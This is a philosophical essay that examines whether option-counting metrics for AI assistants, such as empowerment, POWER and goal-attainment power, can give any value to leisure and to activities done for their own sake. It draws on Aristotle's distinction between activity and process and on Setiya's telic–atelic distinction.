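# Leisure, play and activities done for their own sake: what metrics that count options leave out

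## The question: what is an evening worth if it leads to nothing?

Philosophers have long written about leisure, play and other activities that people do for their own sake. Aristotle gave such activities a central place in a good life. In the twentieth century, the German philosopher Josef Pieper defended leisure, Bernard Suits defended games, and the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied flow, the feeling of being absorbed in an activity. All four thought that some of the best things in a life are valuable in themselves, whatever they make possible later.

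Some AI researchers have recently proposed building assistants that help a person by increasing the number of futures that person could bring about. Such an assistant would rely on a more or less refined count of possibilities. An hour of music that opens up nothing afterwards seems to add nothing to that count. It takes some work to establish whether this is true and, if so, how much it matters.

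### Ana's evening

Ana has a free evening. She can go to a course, play in an amateur string quartet with no audience and no concert coming up, go to bed early, or sit and wait blankly for the evening to pass.

Philosophers would compare these by their instrumental and final value. Something has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. A bus ticket has only instrumental value, because people want it only for the ride. "Final" here means that there is no further answer to the question "what for?", not that something comes last in time. Ana may say she takes the course to get a better job, and that she wants the job for the money and the money for what she would do with it. Sooner or later she gets to something she wants without a further reason, and playing quartets is a plausible example.

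Many things are useful and also have final value. An autotelic activity (from the Greek *autos*, self, and *telos*, end) is one that a person does for its own sake. The word describes Ana's reason for playing but not how good the playing is, since people also do fairly worthless things for their own sake.

In these terms, the course is mostly instrumental, and so is the early night, because sleep restores Ana's capacity to act tomorrow. The blank waiting has neither kind of value. Suppose Ana would wake up in exactly the same position after playing in the quartet as after waiting, with the same skills, friends, money and amount of sleep. This is artificial, since an evening of playing affects the player and her friendships. But most people would still say that the quartet was the better evening, and if everything afterwards is the same, the difference can only lie in the evening itself.

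### Counting what a person could do

An option-counting metric scores a situation by how many different outcomes a person could bring about from it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. *Empowerment* suggests that they rely on the rule of thumb that, all else being equal, it is better to be prepared and to keep one's options open. The same rule would explain why people prefer being rich, healthy and free to being poor, sick and locked up.

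The research behind such metrics is about two decades old. In *Empowerment*, which gave the idea its name, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a general-purpose drive for artificial agents, so that designers would not have to write and tune a new utility function for each case. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) described an assistant that acts to raise the empowerment of the human it works with rather than its own. Empowerment here is roughly the most information, in bits, that the person's possible actions could carry into later states of the world. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) found a way to estimate a related quantity in settings too large for the earlier methods. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026),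 Heitzig and Potham measured goals instead of information, using a logarithmic count of the possible goals a person could reach, weighted by how reliably she could reach them.

A toy case from Du and colleagues shows why "different" and "could bring about" both matter in the definition. A robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person wants to get through C. Door A is too small for her, and door D leads to the same place as C. Opening A adds no outcome that she could bring about, and opening D as well as C adds no different outcome, so a robot that opened all four doors would gain nothing over one that opened B and C. A robot that counts correctly opens B and C, so she can walk through C without telling it where she wants to go.

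Salge and colleagues state explicitly that empowerment assigns a value to each state of the world and does not consider the path an agent takes through it. It measures an agent's ability to change its future, whether or not the agent uses that ability. Applied to Ana, it scores an evening by the positions the evening puts her in. Some versions add up the scores at every moment, including those during the evening, but each score still measures what she could make happen from that moment.

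### Why build an assistant that ignores goals?

The obvious way to help Ana is to find out what she wants and help her get it. Much earlier work on AI assistance takes this approach. In the standard formal version, called an assistance game, the person and the machine work toward the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to infer it from her behavior.

The inference can go wrong because people may pursue their goals poorly, as Myers and colleagues note, or may not know what their goals are, or may change them. Heitzig and Potham cite arguments that human goals are also non-identifiable, which means that several sets of goals can fit a person's behavior equally well, however much of it is observed. An assistant that has seen Ana go to her course three weeks running might conclude that she wants the qualification, but she might be going because a friend goes,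 and tonight she might rather play.

Du and colleagues simulated how a wrong guess about a person's goal can make an assistant less helpful. A simulated person on a grid heads for a goal square, but blocks that only the assistant can move stand in the way. In one version, four blocks trap the person on all sides. When the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates that included the true one, the person reached it in all 100 trials, after 2.57 steps on average. When the assistant treated every square as a candidate, the success rate fell to 50 percent. With two candidates that were both wrong, it was 55 percent.

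In the failed trials, the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. The person then stood next to the block and waited. Standing still gave the assistant no new evidence, so nothing moved until the trial ended at 1,000 steps. An assistant that ignored goals, and instead moved blocks to increase the number of distinct arrangements that could result, got the person to the goal every time, but more slowly, taking 4.8 steps on average.

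The case for counting options rests partly on robustness. Du and colleagues agree that an assistant should guess a person's goal if it can guess well. Counting options is useful when the list of possible goals is long or wrong, as it normally is when someone tries to help a stranger.

Myers and colleagues got a similar result in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained to imitate recorded behavior. In a cramped kitchen, their assistant scored about 91. An assistant that inferred the partner's reward scored 39, lower than the 69 scored by one that acted at random. They did not test the method on real people. Du and colleagues tested a simplified stand-in for empowerment with real people in a simulated moon landing, where players steer a craft to a site between two flags, and it raised the players' success rate.

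All of these tests count goals reached, such as getting to a square, preparing a dish or landing a craft. That is a sensible way to test an assistant, and the results are good evidence that counting options helps people reach their goals. But they provide no evidence about activities whose value doesn't lie in reaching a goal.

Another motive has less to do with error. When heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear them or carry the person through. Du and colleagues want an assistant that clears the way, so that the person stays the main actor. Heitzig and Potham worry more broadly that AI systems could take power away from people, suddenly or gradually, and they regard the ability to pursue diverse goals as essential for wellbeing. Their working hypothesis in the 2026 paper is that a completely goal-agnostic approach may be enough to make AI systems both safe and useful. Their robot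 models how people would behave given different goals, but it does not infer which goal anyone actually has.

This idea is attractive for someone like Ana because an assistant that assumes nothing about what she wants can't nag her toward someone else's version of a good evening. Any problem with it must come from counting options.

### Two claims to keep apart

The weak claim is that an option-counting metric assigns no value to the activity itself. If playing in the quartet and blank waiting leave Ana with the same range of possible outcomes throughout, they get the same score.

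The strong claim is that an assistant maximizing such a metric would therefore steer people away from leisure. On this view, because the metric counts Ana's evenings of music as zero, the assistant would push her to spend fewer evenings on music and more on whatever raises the count.

The weak claim is about a definition, so one can test it by going through the mathematics, and the early signs favor it. Empowerment has no term for goals or for how an hour goes. The measure that Heitzig and Potham use does include goals, but it represents each goal as a set of world states that a person would like. Ana's playing would have to count as one of those states. Perhaps it can, since "Ana is playing in a quartet" describes a way the world might be, but counting it as something she could achieve is different from counting what it is worth to her.

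The technical literature already contains a different complaint about these metrics, which is easy to mistake for the weak claim. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) describe a person with four possible goals and a board of seven switches that have no effect on any of them. The assistant can make either the goals or the switches respond to her actions, but not both. Her empowerment is higher with the switches, at 9 bits against about 3.7, even though she then can't reach any of her possible goals. They do not claim that any of the measures they study is a safe objective by itself. Their example shows that a metric can count options nobody wants. A metric that counted only the outcomes that matter to Ana would avoid that fault, but it would still be a count of outcomes.

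A defender of option counting can easily accept the weak claim. Options are worth having because people use them for things that have final value, and on this view the assistant's job is to give Ana options and let her decide what to use them for. A metric that leaves out the worth of playing a quartet is then no more defective than a fuel gauge that leaves out the worth of the trip. I think this reply is largely right about the metric.

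 It gets weaker once a machine acts to push the number up, because the gauge then has a hand on the wheel.

Even so, the strong claim needs more than the weak one. A metric that gives the quartet no credit gives the blank waiting none either, so the two evenings score the same and an assistant has no reason to work against the quartet. It would have a reason only if some other use of the evening scored higher. The course probably does, since it teaches Ana things she can use. The early night may too, because it leaves her fitter to act the next day. An assistant that recommends the early night for that reason is protecting her capacity to act, which doesn't show that it gives leisure any weight.

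The assistant also needs some influence over which evening she picks. It has that influence if it arranges her calendar or decides which invitations to mention. If it only clears hallways and opens doors, it might unlock the rehearsal room along with everything else, because a quartet she could join is one more option. The option count must also have enough weight in the assistant's decisions to change what it does. Du and colleagues add empowerment to whatever other reward their assistant has, with an adjustable weight. Heitzig and Potham have their robot choose higher-scoring actions more often, but not always the highest-scoring one, partly because they expect their metrics to miss important aspects of power.

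The best early evidence for the strong claim comes from people who want the approach to work. Myers and colleagues say perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment is that it may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits what else the person can do. Their example is a family that chooses to have a child and then has far fewer choices about where to go on vacation. They do not want an assistant to get in the way of families having children, but they report no experiment testing whether one would.

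In this example, having a child reduces the number of options, at least for vacations, while Ana's quartet was only supposed to leave it unchanged. But committing to play with three other people every Tuesday for years also rules out other plans on many evenings, so the two cases start to look alike.

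## How option-counting metrics score an hour

The weak claim is that an option-counting metric gives the activity itself no value. Testing it means checking the formulas for three metrics: empowerment, Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power, and POWER, which averages how well an agent could do under many different reward functions. They differ in how they treat the present moment, which is where any value that playing has while Ana is playing would have to appear.

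### Empowerment

Suppose Ana tosses a coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off. Someone in the next room who hasn't seen the coin doesn't know whether the lamp is on. In information theory, entropy measures this uncertainty, and it is one bit for two equally likely outcomes. If the person learns how Ana set the switch, and the switch works, no uncertainty remains. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty, here 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the switch is broken and the lamp flickers at random, learning how Ana set it leaves the uncertainty at one bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0.

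With A for Ana's action and S for the later state of the world, the formula is:

MI(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the entropy of the later state, −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), where p(s) is the probability of state s and the sum runs over all possible states. H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains once the action is known.

Mutual information depends on how often Ana chooses each action. If she always switches the lamp on, it is always lit, so an observer has nothing to learn and the result is zero, even though the switch works perfectly. Klyubin and colleagues therefore took the highest value that any mix of actions could produce:

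Empowerment = the maximum of MI(A; S) over all p(a), given the present state

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, the most information that a noisy channel such as a telephone line can reliably carry. Ana's actions are the channel's input, and the later state is its output. A switch that works nine times out of ten, and does the opposite the tenth time, has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, a little over half that of a perfect switch. The mix of actions that gives the maximum is used only to score the state, and Ana need not behave that way.

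If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent could reach. Klyubin and colleagues first illustrated this with a maze on a grid. At each step, the agent moves one square north, east, south or west, or stays put, so there are 3,125 possible sequences of five steps. On an open grid, these lead to only 61 different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, and walls lower it.

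The 3,125 possible five-step sequences end on only 61 different squares. An agent that moves one square north, one east, one south and one west, and then pauses, ends up where it started. So does an agent that stands still for five steps, and the formula counts the two as a single outcome. By this count, going for a stroll and coming home is the same outcome as staying in a chair.

### POWER

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) investigated whether most goals would give a capable AI agent a reason to seek power. They needed a measure of power to answer this question, not to design an assistant, and they began with the philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals.

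A reward function R stands for a goal by giving each state s a number, R(s). V(s, R) is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from s. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its size. The average of V over many reward functions is a natural first measure of power, but Turner and colleagues found two problems with it. It includes a reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ). They fixed both problems in their definition:

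POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the first weight. The remaining weights add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction at the front makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per step, starting with the next step.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a state the agent can never leave, POWER is 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With k such states, it is k/(k + 1). Turner and colleagues also calculate that POWER is about 0.58 when the agent can visit the second of two states only every other step and γ is close to 1. POWER therefore depends on how much time an agent could spend in a good state, and in that respect it is closer to the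 ordinary idea of a good evening than a count of end points is.

Because POWER subtracts R(s), it can score Ana the same whether she is playing or has yet to start, even if playing is the only thing anyone could want. Suppose every reward function in the average gives 1 for "Ana is playing" and 0 for everything else, and she can start or stop at any step. If she is playing now, she can carry on and collect 1 at every later step, so POWER is 1. If she is waiting blankly, she can pick up her viola at the next step and collect 1 from then on, so POWER is again 1.

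Turner and colleagues prove a general bound on such differences. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the two states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

The subtraction makes sense in a measure of control, because nobody can change the state they are already in. But if playing is good for its own sake, it is good while Ana is playing, and the subtraction removes that moment from the score.

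### Goal-attainment power

In Heitzig and Potham's measure, where a goal g is a set of states, C(s, g) stands for how capable a person is of attaining g from state s:

C(s, g) = 1 if s belongs to g

C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, if s does not belong to g

If the goal is still unmet when the model reaches its last state, C is 0. C is the probability of reaching the goal, discounted for delay. With γ at 0.99, a goal that Ana is certain to reach in three steps has a C of 0.99³, or about 0.97. The average uses a model of how Ana would behave if she had that goal, and the model can include her habits and mistakes.

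Her power in state s combines these numbers for all the goals she might have:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta), which is greater than 1, gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham explain it by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With ζ at 2, the certain outcomes add up to 1² + 1² = 2, which is one bit. The coin tosses have four possible results, each reachable with a probability of one half, so they add up to 4 × (½)² = 1, which is zero bits. If ζ were 1, the two choices would tie at one bit.

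They recommend a value of 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose freely among eight outcomes has 3 bits of power. If one of the eight happens at random whatever she does, she has −3 bits.

The first line of the definition sets C to 1 once Ana is in a goal state, and the calculation for that goal stops. If the goal is an activity, such as "Ana is playing", she attains it in full with the first note, and C is the same whether she plays for a minute or until midnight.

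Heitzig and Potham also adopt an axiom they call neutrality. Ana's power may depend on how many goals have each value of C, but not on which goals they are. Swapping "Ana is playing" and "Ana is staring at the wall" throughout the list would leave the score unchanged. They have a good reason for the axiom, since their robot is supposed to work without ranking people's goals. But it rules out valuing the ability to play more than the ability to stare at a wall.

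### Scoring Ana's evening

Suppose that after an evening of blank waiting, Ana could bring about eight different outcomes the next day, such as finishing some overdue work or visiting her sister. After the quartet, she could bring about the same eight. After an early night, she would also be fresh enough for a long hike, which makes nine. After the course, she could do two new things in addition to the original eight, which makes ten. In each case, she is certain to succeed at whichever one she tries.

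For POWER, we also assume that she can stay in the outcome she picks and that rewards are random as before. For goal-attainment power, we treat each outcome as one goal and ignore discounting and any goal she has already attained.

| Evening | Outcomes open the next day | Empowerment and goal-attainment power (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 10 | 3.32 | 0.909 |
| Early night | 9 | 3.17 | 0.900 |
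| Quartet | 8 | 3.00 | 0.889 |
| Blank waiting | 8 | 3.00 | 0.889 |

The quartet and the blank waiting tie on all three measures. The tie doesn't depend on the number eight. Each score depends only on what Ana's actions could lead to from her state at the end of the evening, so two evenings that leave her in the same state get the same score. Better data about Ana would not break the tie, because the formulas include nothing about the evening itself.

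The agreement about the other evenings is less secure because it depends on assuming that every outcome is certain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which actions had uncertain results. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal-attainment power. The agreement between the rankings averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The metrics can therefore rank the course and the early night in different orders. None of them can score the quartet above the waiting if both lead to the same state.

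The early night scores 0.17 bits higher than the quartet, and the hike accounts for the whole difference. If Ana were already well rested, sleep would add no new outcome and would tie with blank waiting too.

Goal-attainment power can also reflect rest because C depends on how well a person carries out her plans. If a tired Ana could try for the same eight goals but would succeed at each only 95 percent of the time, her power would be 2.85 bits instead of 3. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting a person's quality of judgment vary from state to state, and note that the robot would then have an incentive to favor states in which people decide better. They cite, as a possible source of data, research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. Such a robot might protect Ana's sleep well, but it would have no such reason to protect a lazy Sunday that leaves her no sharper on Monday.

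### A small credit for the present

Unlike POWER, goal-attainment power counts the present state. A goal that Ana has already attained contributes 1 to the sum, while a goal she could attain at the next step contributes only γ^ζ. So it seems the quartet could get some credit while she is playing.

Suppose there are eight possible goals, one of which is "Ana is playing", with γ at 0.99 and ζ at 2. If Ana has attained none of them but could attain any of them at the next step, the sum is 8 × 0.9801 and her power is 2.971 bits. If she is playing, the sum is 1 + 7 × 0.9801 and her power is 2.975 bits. In this example, the metric responds to what she is doing now, but only by 0.004 bits.

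Ana gets the credit because she doesn't have to wait for the goal of playing, so its size depends on the discount and not on anything about music. If γ were 0.5, the same step from not playing to playing would raise her power from 1 bit to 1.46 bits. As γ approaches 1, the credit shrinks to zero.

The comparison also breaks one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms for their metric, coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one possible goal. They describe it as a very weak form of goal-agnosticism, and it keeps power from falling below zero. If it holds, "Ana is waiting blankly" must belong to some goal, since someone might want just that. If the eight goals include one for playing and one for waiting, then whichever she is doing, she has attained one goal and could attain the other seven at the next step, so her power is 2.975 bits either way. She can't be in a state where she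 has attained nothing, which would score 2.971.

Whether the quartet scores higher than blank waiting depends on how finely someone has divided up the list of goals. Ana is also with friends and out of the house, so the quartet could count as attaining three of the eight goals, which would give her 2.982 bits of power. But blank waiting can attain several goals too, such as being at home, sitting down and spending no money. Heitzig and Potham warn that some goals may come in many more variations than others, or be much broader, and that this would distort the score.

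Their alternative drops the separate list and treats each single state as a goal. It has a simple form:

2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ Pr(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and Pr(s′) is the probability that Ana gets to s′ if she is trying to. The 1 at the front is the credit for the state she is in now, and it is the same in every state, whether she is playing Haydn or looking at the ceiling.

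### Adding up the hours

All the scores in the table describe Ana's position after the evening. Scoring each hour and adding up the results would include the evening itself, but only by counting the options she has at each moment. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, the robot's long-term objective is a discounted sum of scores, one for each moment, and each score depends only on how much power people have at that moment. If Ana has 3 bits of power during each of three hours of playing, and 3 bits during each of three hours of waiting, the totals are equal.

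The 2026 paper makes this an axiom called "momentism". The value of a course of events can depend only on its sequence of power scores. Two evenings with the same sequence therefore count as equally good, whatever happens in them.

If the sequences differ, the quartet could easily score lower. Halfway through a slow movement, with three people relying on her, Ana may have less freedom over the next hour than if she were at home by the phone. She can still put down her viola and leave, and if leaving has no consequences, the count hardly changes. It drops if leaving takes time or does lasting damage, for instance because the others wouldn't ask her again. If playing left her with four possible outcomes for the next hour instead of eight, that hour would score 2 bits instead of 3.

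The 2026 formula makes such a dip more expensive than a plain sum would, because Heitzig and Potham want the robot to even out people's power over time:

T = −log₂ Σ γᵗ × 2^(−η × P(t))

P(t) is the power of everyone concerned at step t. If Ana is the only person, one can take it to be her own power. The number η (eta) is positive and sets how strongly the formula penalizes unevenness. With η at 1 and no discounting, two hours at 3 bits each give a T of 2.00. An hour at 2 bits followed by an hour at 4 bits gives 1.68, although the average is the same. (T is useful only for comparing stretches of equal length.)

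For people at risk of losing control over their lives, this is a sensible precaution, since extra freedom next year doesn't make up for being powerless now. But the formula doesn't account for why the options shrank. Ana's hour scores the same whether she has 2 bits of power because she promised three friends she would stay until the end or because someone locked her in.

### Counting whole evenings instead of end points

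The trouble may come from looking only at states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work with trajectories, which are sequences of states over a fixed period. Their version of empowerment measures how much information a person's actions could carry into the entire trajectory when she can adjust each action to what has happened so far. If the result of every action is certain, it equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of trajectories an observer could tell apart. Walking in a circle and standing still now count as two possibilities.

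This changes Ana's score before the evening begins. Suppose she can play or wait in each of three hours, and every combination leaves her in the same position at the end. Counting end points gives one outcome, or 0 bits, while counting trajectories gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, or 3 bits. An assistant that locked away her viola would reduce the trajectory score to 0, so an assistant maximizing that score would have a reason to leave the viola where she can reach it. For leisure, this is an improvement over counting end points, which gives the assistant no such reason.

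The measure still doesn't give the playing any value, because it counts playing as something she could do, with the same weight as any other option. The 3 bits belong to the whole set of eight possible evenings, including the one in which she never plays. After an hour of either playing or waiting, she has four possible ways to spend the rest of the evening, so the score is 2 bits in both cases. She would also start the evening with 3 bits if her only choice each hour were between waiting on the sofa and waiting on the floor.

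Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also define goals as sets of trajectories. Their examples are "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" and "never enter the room", which both concern a path rather than a single state. "Ana plays all evening" is also such a goal, so the duration of an activity can matter under this definition. They point out that goals defined as sets of states can express the same goals if each state includes a record of how it was reached.

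The scoring of such a goal is less favorable to leisure. The metric finds the first moment at which the events so far guarantee that the person has met the goal, and discounts by the time it takes to get there. With steps of an hour and γ at 0.99, "Ana plays for at least an hour" is certain after one hour and can score 0.99. "Ana plays for all three hours" is certain only after three, and can score at most 0.97. The longer an activity has to last, the later the goal counts as met, and the less it contributes. Setting γ to 1 is also allowed, and removes the penalty. But even then the evening counts as something Ana accomplishes at its end, so if a power cut stopped the music after two hours, those hours would count for nothing toward the three-hour goal.

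They also drop the coverage axiom and assume that the person has attained no goals at the start. That makes sense for their proofs, but it removes the small credit that goal-attainment power gives for the present state.

Their paper centers on goal revelation, the mutual information between a person's goal and her trajectory. It measures how much an observer could learn about what she wanted from watching what happened. Suppose Ana is equally likely to want to play or to wait, and gets what she wants 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent of cases she does neither, which gives no clue about her goal. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits. Now suppose that in the 90 percent of cases where she got what she wanted, she gets the other activity instead. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out her goal in those cases, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits, although she never gets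 what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues present this as a reason not to treat goal revelation as a measure of success. Goal revelation also can't include the value of playing, since it stays the same when playing and waiting are swapped.

So measures defined on whole trajectories can distinguish an evening of music from an evening of waiting, which the simpler ones can't, but they don't rank one above the other. To rank them, a designer would have to add a weight that makes an hour of playing count for more than an hour of waiting. The mathematics would be easy, but the designer would have to decide which activities deserve the extra weight, or find out from Ana, and option counting was meant to make both unnecessary.

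## Activities that are complete while they are being done

An option-counting metric measures what Ana could do. Aristotle called this capacity *dunamis* and contrasted it with *energeia*, the exercise of a capacity. In Book Theta of *Metaphysics*, he compares the difference between someone who is building and someone who knows how to build to the difference between someone awake and someone asleep, or between someone who is seeing and someone who has sight but keeps her eyes shut. An option count includes Ana's capacity to play the viola even while it is in its case, but *energeia* begins when she takes it out to play.

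Later in the same chapter, Aristotle narrows the word *energeia* to complete activities, which already contain their end while a person is doing them. He distinguishes them from processes (*kinesis*, or movement), which aim at a result outside themselves.

### The tense test

Aristotle distinguishes a complete activity from a process by comparing the present tense with the perfect. He counts an activity as complete if someone who is doing it has, at the same moment, already done it.

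If Ana is looking at the first page of a score, she is seeing the page and has already seen it, so nothing more has to happen for the seeing to be complete. A builder laying stones for a house is building the house but has not yet built it, and once he has built it, he will no longer be building it. The present and perfect tenses therefore apply at the same time to seeing a page, but not to building a house.

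The verb has to have the same object in both tenses. A builder who is building a house may have built the cellar by eight o'clock, but has not yet built the house.

Aristotle groups understanding, thinking, living well and being happy with seeing. He groups learning, walking, losing weight and recovering from an illness with building. He argues that if living well were like losing weight, it would have to stop at some point. A dieter is finished when she reaches the weight she wanted, but nobody finishes living well.

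The English perfect can make the test unclear, because "Ana has walked" may mean only that she did some walking earlier. Burnyeat (2022), in *Kinēsis vs. energeia*, argues that the passage is about aspect, not tense. Tense places an action in time, while aspect presents it as under way or complete. On this reading, Aristotle asks whether an action that is still under way already counts as complete.

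### Pleasure has no unfinished half

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses a similar contrast to explain pleasure. Temple builders fit stones together, flute columns and make a base. Each job differs in kind from the others and from making the whole temple, so no single job is itself the making of a temple. Pleasure, like seeing, is complete at any moment, and more time does not add anything that was missing.

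Two hours of playing may still be better than one. Aristotle's claim is about what kind of thing a pleasure is, not whether more of it is better. The second hour gives Ana more of what she already had, while the last months on a building site give the owner a house he didn't have before.

Aristotle thinks pleasure comes with an activity and completes it, as bloom comes with youth. On this account, Ana's pleasure comes while she is playing rather than afterwards, so it isn't a product that would make her playing a process. Pleasure is greatest when a sense in good condition is at work on a fine object, and one of his examples is a musician exercising his hearing on tunes. When attention slackens, the pleasure dulls too, which is why nobody feels pleasure continuously.

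### Does the passage belong in the *Metaphysics*?

Scholars disagree about this. Only one of the two manuscript families contains the tense test, and Thomas Aquinas wrote his commentary from a Latin translation that lacked it. In a study first published in 2008, Burnyeat thinks that Aristotle probably wrote the passage, but not for Book Theta. He calls it a "freak performance" and warns against reading its distinction into Book 10 of the *Ethics*.

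Many scholars have accepted Burnyeat's conclusion, according to Chame (2022) in *The Non-kinetic Origins of Aristotle's Concept of Ἐνέργεια*. Chame himself argues that Aristotle already drew the distinction in his early works. Francisco Gonzalez made the main case against Burnyeat in *Being as Activity* (2019), arguing that Book Theta needs the passage. In *The Ancient Reception of the Distinction Between 'Activity' (Energeia) and 'Motion' (Kinêsis)*, Gonzalez (2025) adds that ancient readers knew the passage, since Plotinus attacked it in the third century and Iamblichus defended it. Fazzo (2025) replies in *About the Passage in Metaphysics Θ 6.1048b18-35* that they could have known the idea without knowing the passage. She thinks the passage comes from a later period, when Neoplatonists were reworking Aristotle's ideas.

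The dispute affects how much of the theory we can attribute to Aristotle. We can safely attribute to him the claim that seeing and pleasure are complete at any moment and that building is not, because he says so in the *Ethics*. He doesn't use the tense test there. Only the disputed passage uses it to separate complete activities from processes. It can still be a good test even if someone else wrote that passage.

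### Walking, and walking home

Plotinus thought Aristotle's test for complete activities was a bad one. Gonzalez explains that Plotinus challenged walking, the weakest example on Aristotle's list. Someone who walks is fully walking from the first step. If she is going to a shop, she still has distance to cover, but her walking is already complete. In the same way, a builder is fully building from the start, and only the house is incomplete.

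Plotinus is right that Ana is walking from her first step, and Aristotle is right that she hasn't walked home until she gets there. Both can be right because "walking" and "walking home" are two descriptions of the same steps. Linguists call a description telic if it includes an end point that finishes the activity, as "walking home" does, and atelic if it doesn't, as with "walking".

Linguists have several ways of telling atelic activities, such as strolling, from telic ones, such as walking home. One, which the philosopher Antti Kauppinen mentions in *Against Seizing the Day*, is that people can stop an atelic activity but can't finish it. Ana can only stop strolling, but she can stop or finish walking home. Another is the preposition used to say how long the activity took. Ana strolled *for* an hour, but she walked home *in* an hour.

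One can also divide up the time. If "Ana strolled" is true of a whole hour, it is also true of the first half hour. If "Ana walked home" is true of the hour, it isn't true of the first half, when she had only got as far as the river. With D for a description and I for a stretch of time, this gives a definition:

D is atelic if, whenever D is true of I, D is also true of every part of I, down to some smallest size.

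The grain of an activity, meaning the shortest stretch that still counts as doing it, depends on the activity. A tenth of a second in which Ana lifts one foot is not a short stroll, and a quartet has to play at least a few notes before anyone would call it music. Aristotle's standard for seeing and pleasure is stricter, since he thinks they are complete at any moment.

Adding a length of time can turn an atelic description into a telic one. "Ana plays" is atelic, but "Ana plays for at least an hour" has an end point, because she has completed it after an hour. Heitzig and Potham's measure stops calculating for a goal once she has attained it, so it treats even "Ana is playing" as telic.

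### Four hard cases

Ana is at a concert, listening to the second movement of a symphony. She is hearing the symphony, but she hasn't heard it yet, because two movements are still to come. Hearing fails the tense test here, even though it should behave like seeing. J. L. Ackrill, a twentieth-century Oxford scholar of Aristotle, raised this difficulty.

One answer is that "hearing the symphony" is telic, since the last chord finishes it, while "listening to the orchestra" is atelic, and Ana is doing both at once. This solves the problem about tenses but leaves out how the value of a moment can depend on the whole piece, even though she doesn't have to wait for the end to enjoy it. A theme that returns in the finale moves her partly because she heard it half an hour earlier. If she valued only listening to the orchestra, forty minutes of unconnected excerpts would do just as well.

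Walking home and strolling are easier to tell apart, even if Ana takes the same path at the same speed. A shortcut helps her if she is walking home but is irrelevant if she is strolling. If it starts to rain halfway and she takes a taxi, she has failed to walk home, but she has had a stroll.

Playing a quartet to its last bar is telic, so if a string breaks in the finale, the four friends haven't played it through. They may well be annoyed, but they probably wouldn't say the first three movements had been for nothing, whereas three-quarters of a bridge is no use to traffic. They also play the repeats, which they could skip if they only wanted to reach the last bar. They need the goal in order to play the piece properly, but reaching it isn't their only reason to play.

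Raising a child is the hardest activity to classify. In *Midlife* (2017), the MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya uses the telic–atelic distinction and considers parenting complete at every instant. Ridge (2022), in a review of the book, finds this a peculiar example. Much of a parent's day goes to small telic jobs, such as getting a child to brush his teeth or do his homework. Parenting as a whole also has a direction, since parents spend some eighteen years preparing a child to leave home and play a much smaller part in their daily lives.

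Parenting can be described as a telic activity, which has an end point, or as an atelic one, which doesn't. "Raising a child to adulthood" is telic, while "being a parent to someone" is atelic, and a mother whose grown-up daughter visits twice a year is still doing it. But a mother who cared only about being a parent, and not about the child's growing up, would be a bad parent, so doing the atelic activity well includes caring about the telic one.

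Setiya agrees that the two overlap, telling MIT News in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* that people can describe most of what they do at any given time in both ways. A recording of every movement of Ana's bow would therefore not show whether she was playing to get through the piece or for the sake of playing.

### Setiya: how success uses up a project

At forty, Setiya had tenure, a family, two books and some twenty articles. He still thought philosophy worth doing, but he felt that something was missing. He could see that he would finish the paper he was writing, publish it and then write another.

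As Kauppinen reconstructs Setiya's argument, a person who pursues a project works toward finishing it, and so toward the end of her own involvement with something good. Success removes from her life an activity that gave it meaning. She then needs a new project, and success will remove that one as well. Setiya says it is as if people made friends "for the sake of saying goodbye." He grants that projects can succeed and that each may have final value, but he thinks that a life whose meaning came only from projects would keep using up its own sources of meaning.

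The argument comes from Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, who thought that people suffer from wanting things and then from boredom once they have them. Setiya replies that this is not true of atelic activities. Someone who values going for a walk already has what she wants while she is walking, and walking doesn't bring her any closer to being done with it.

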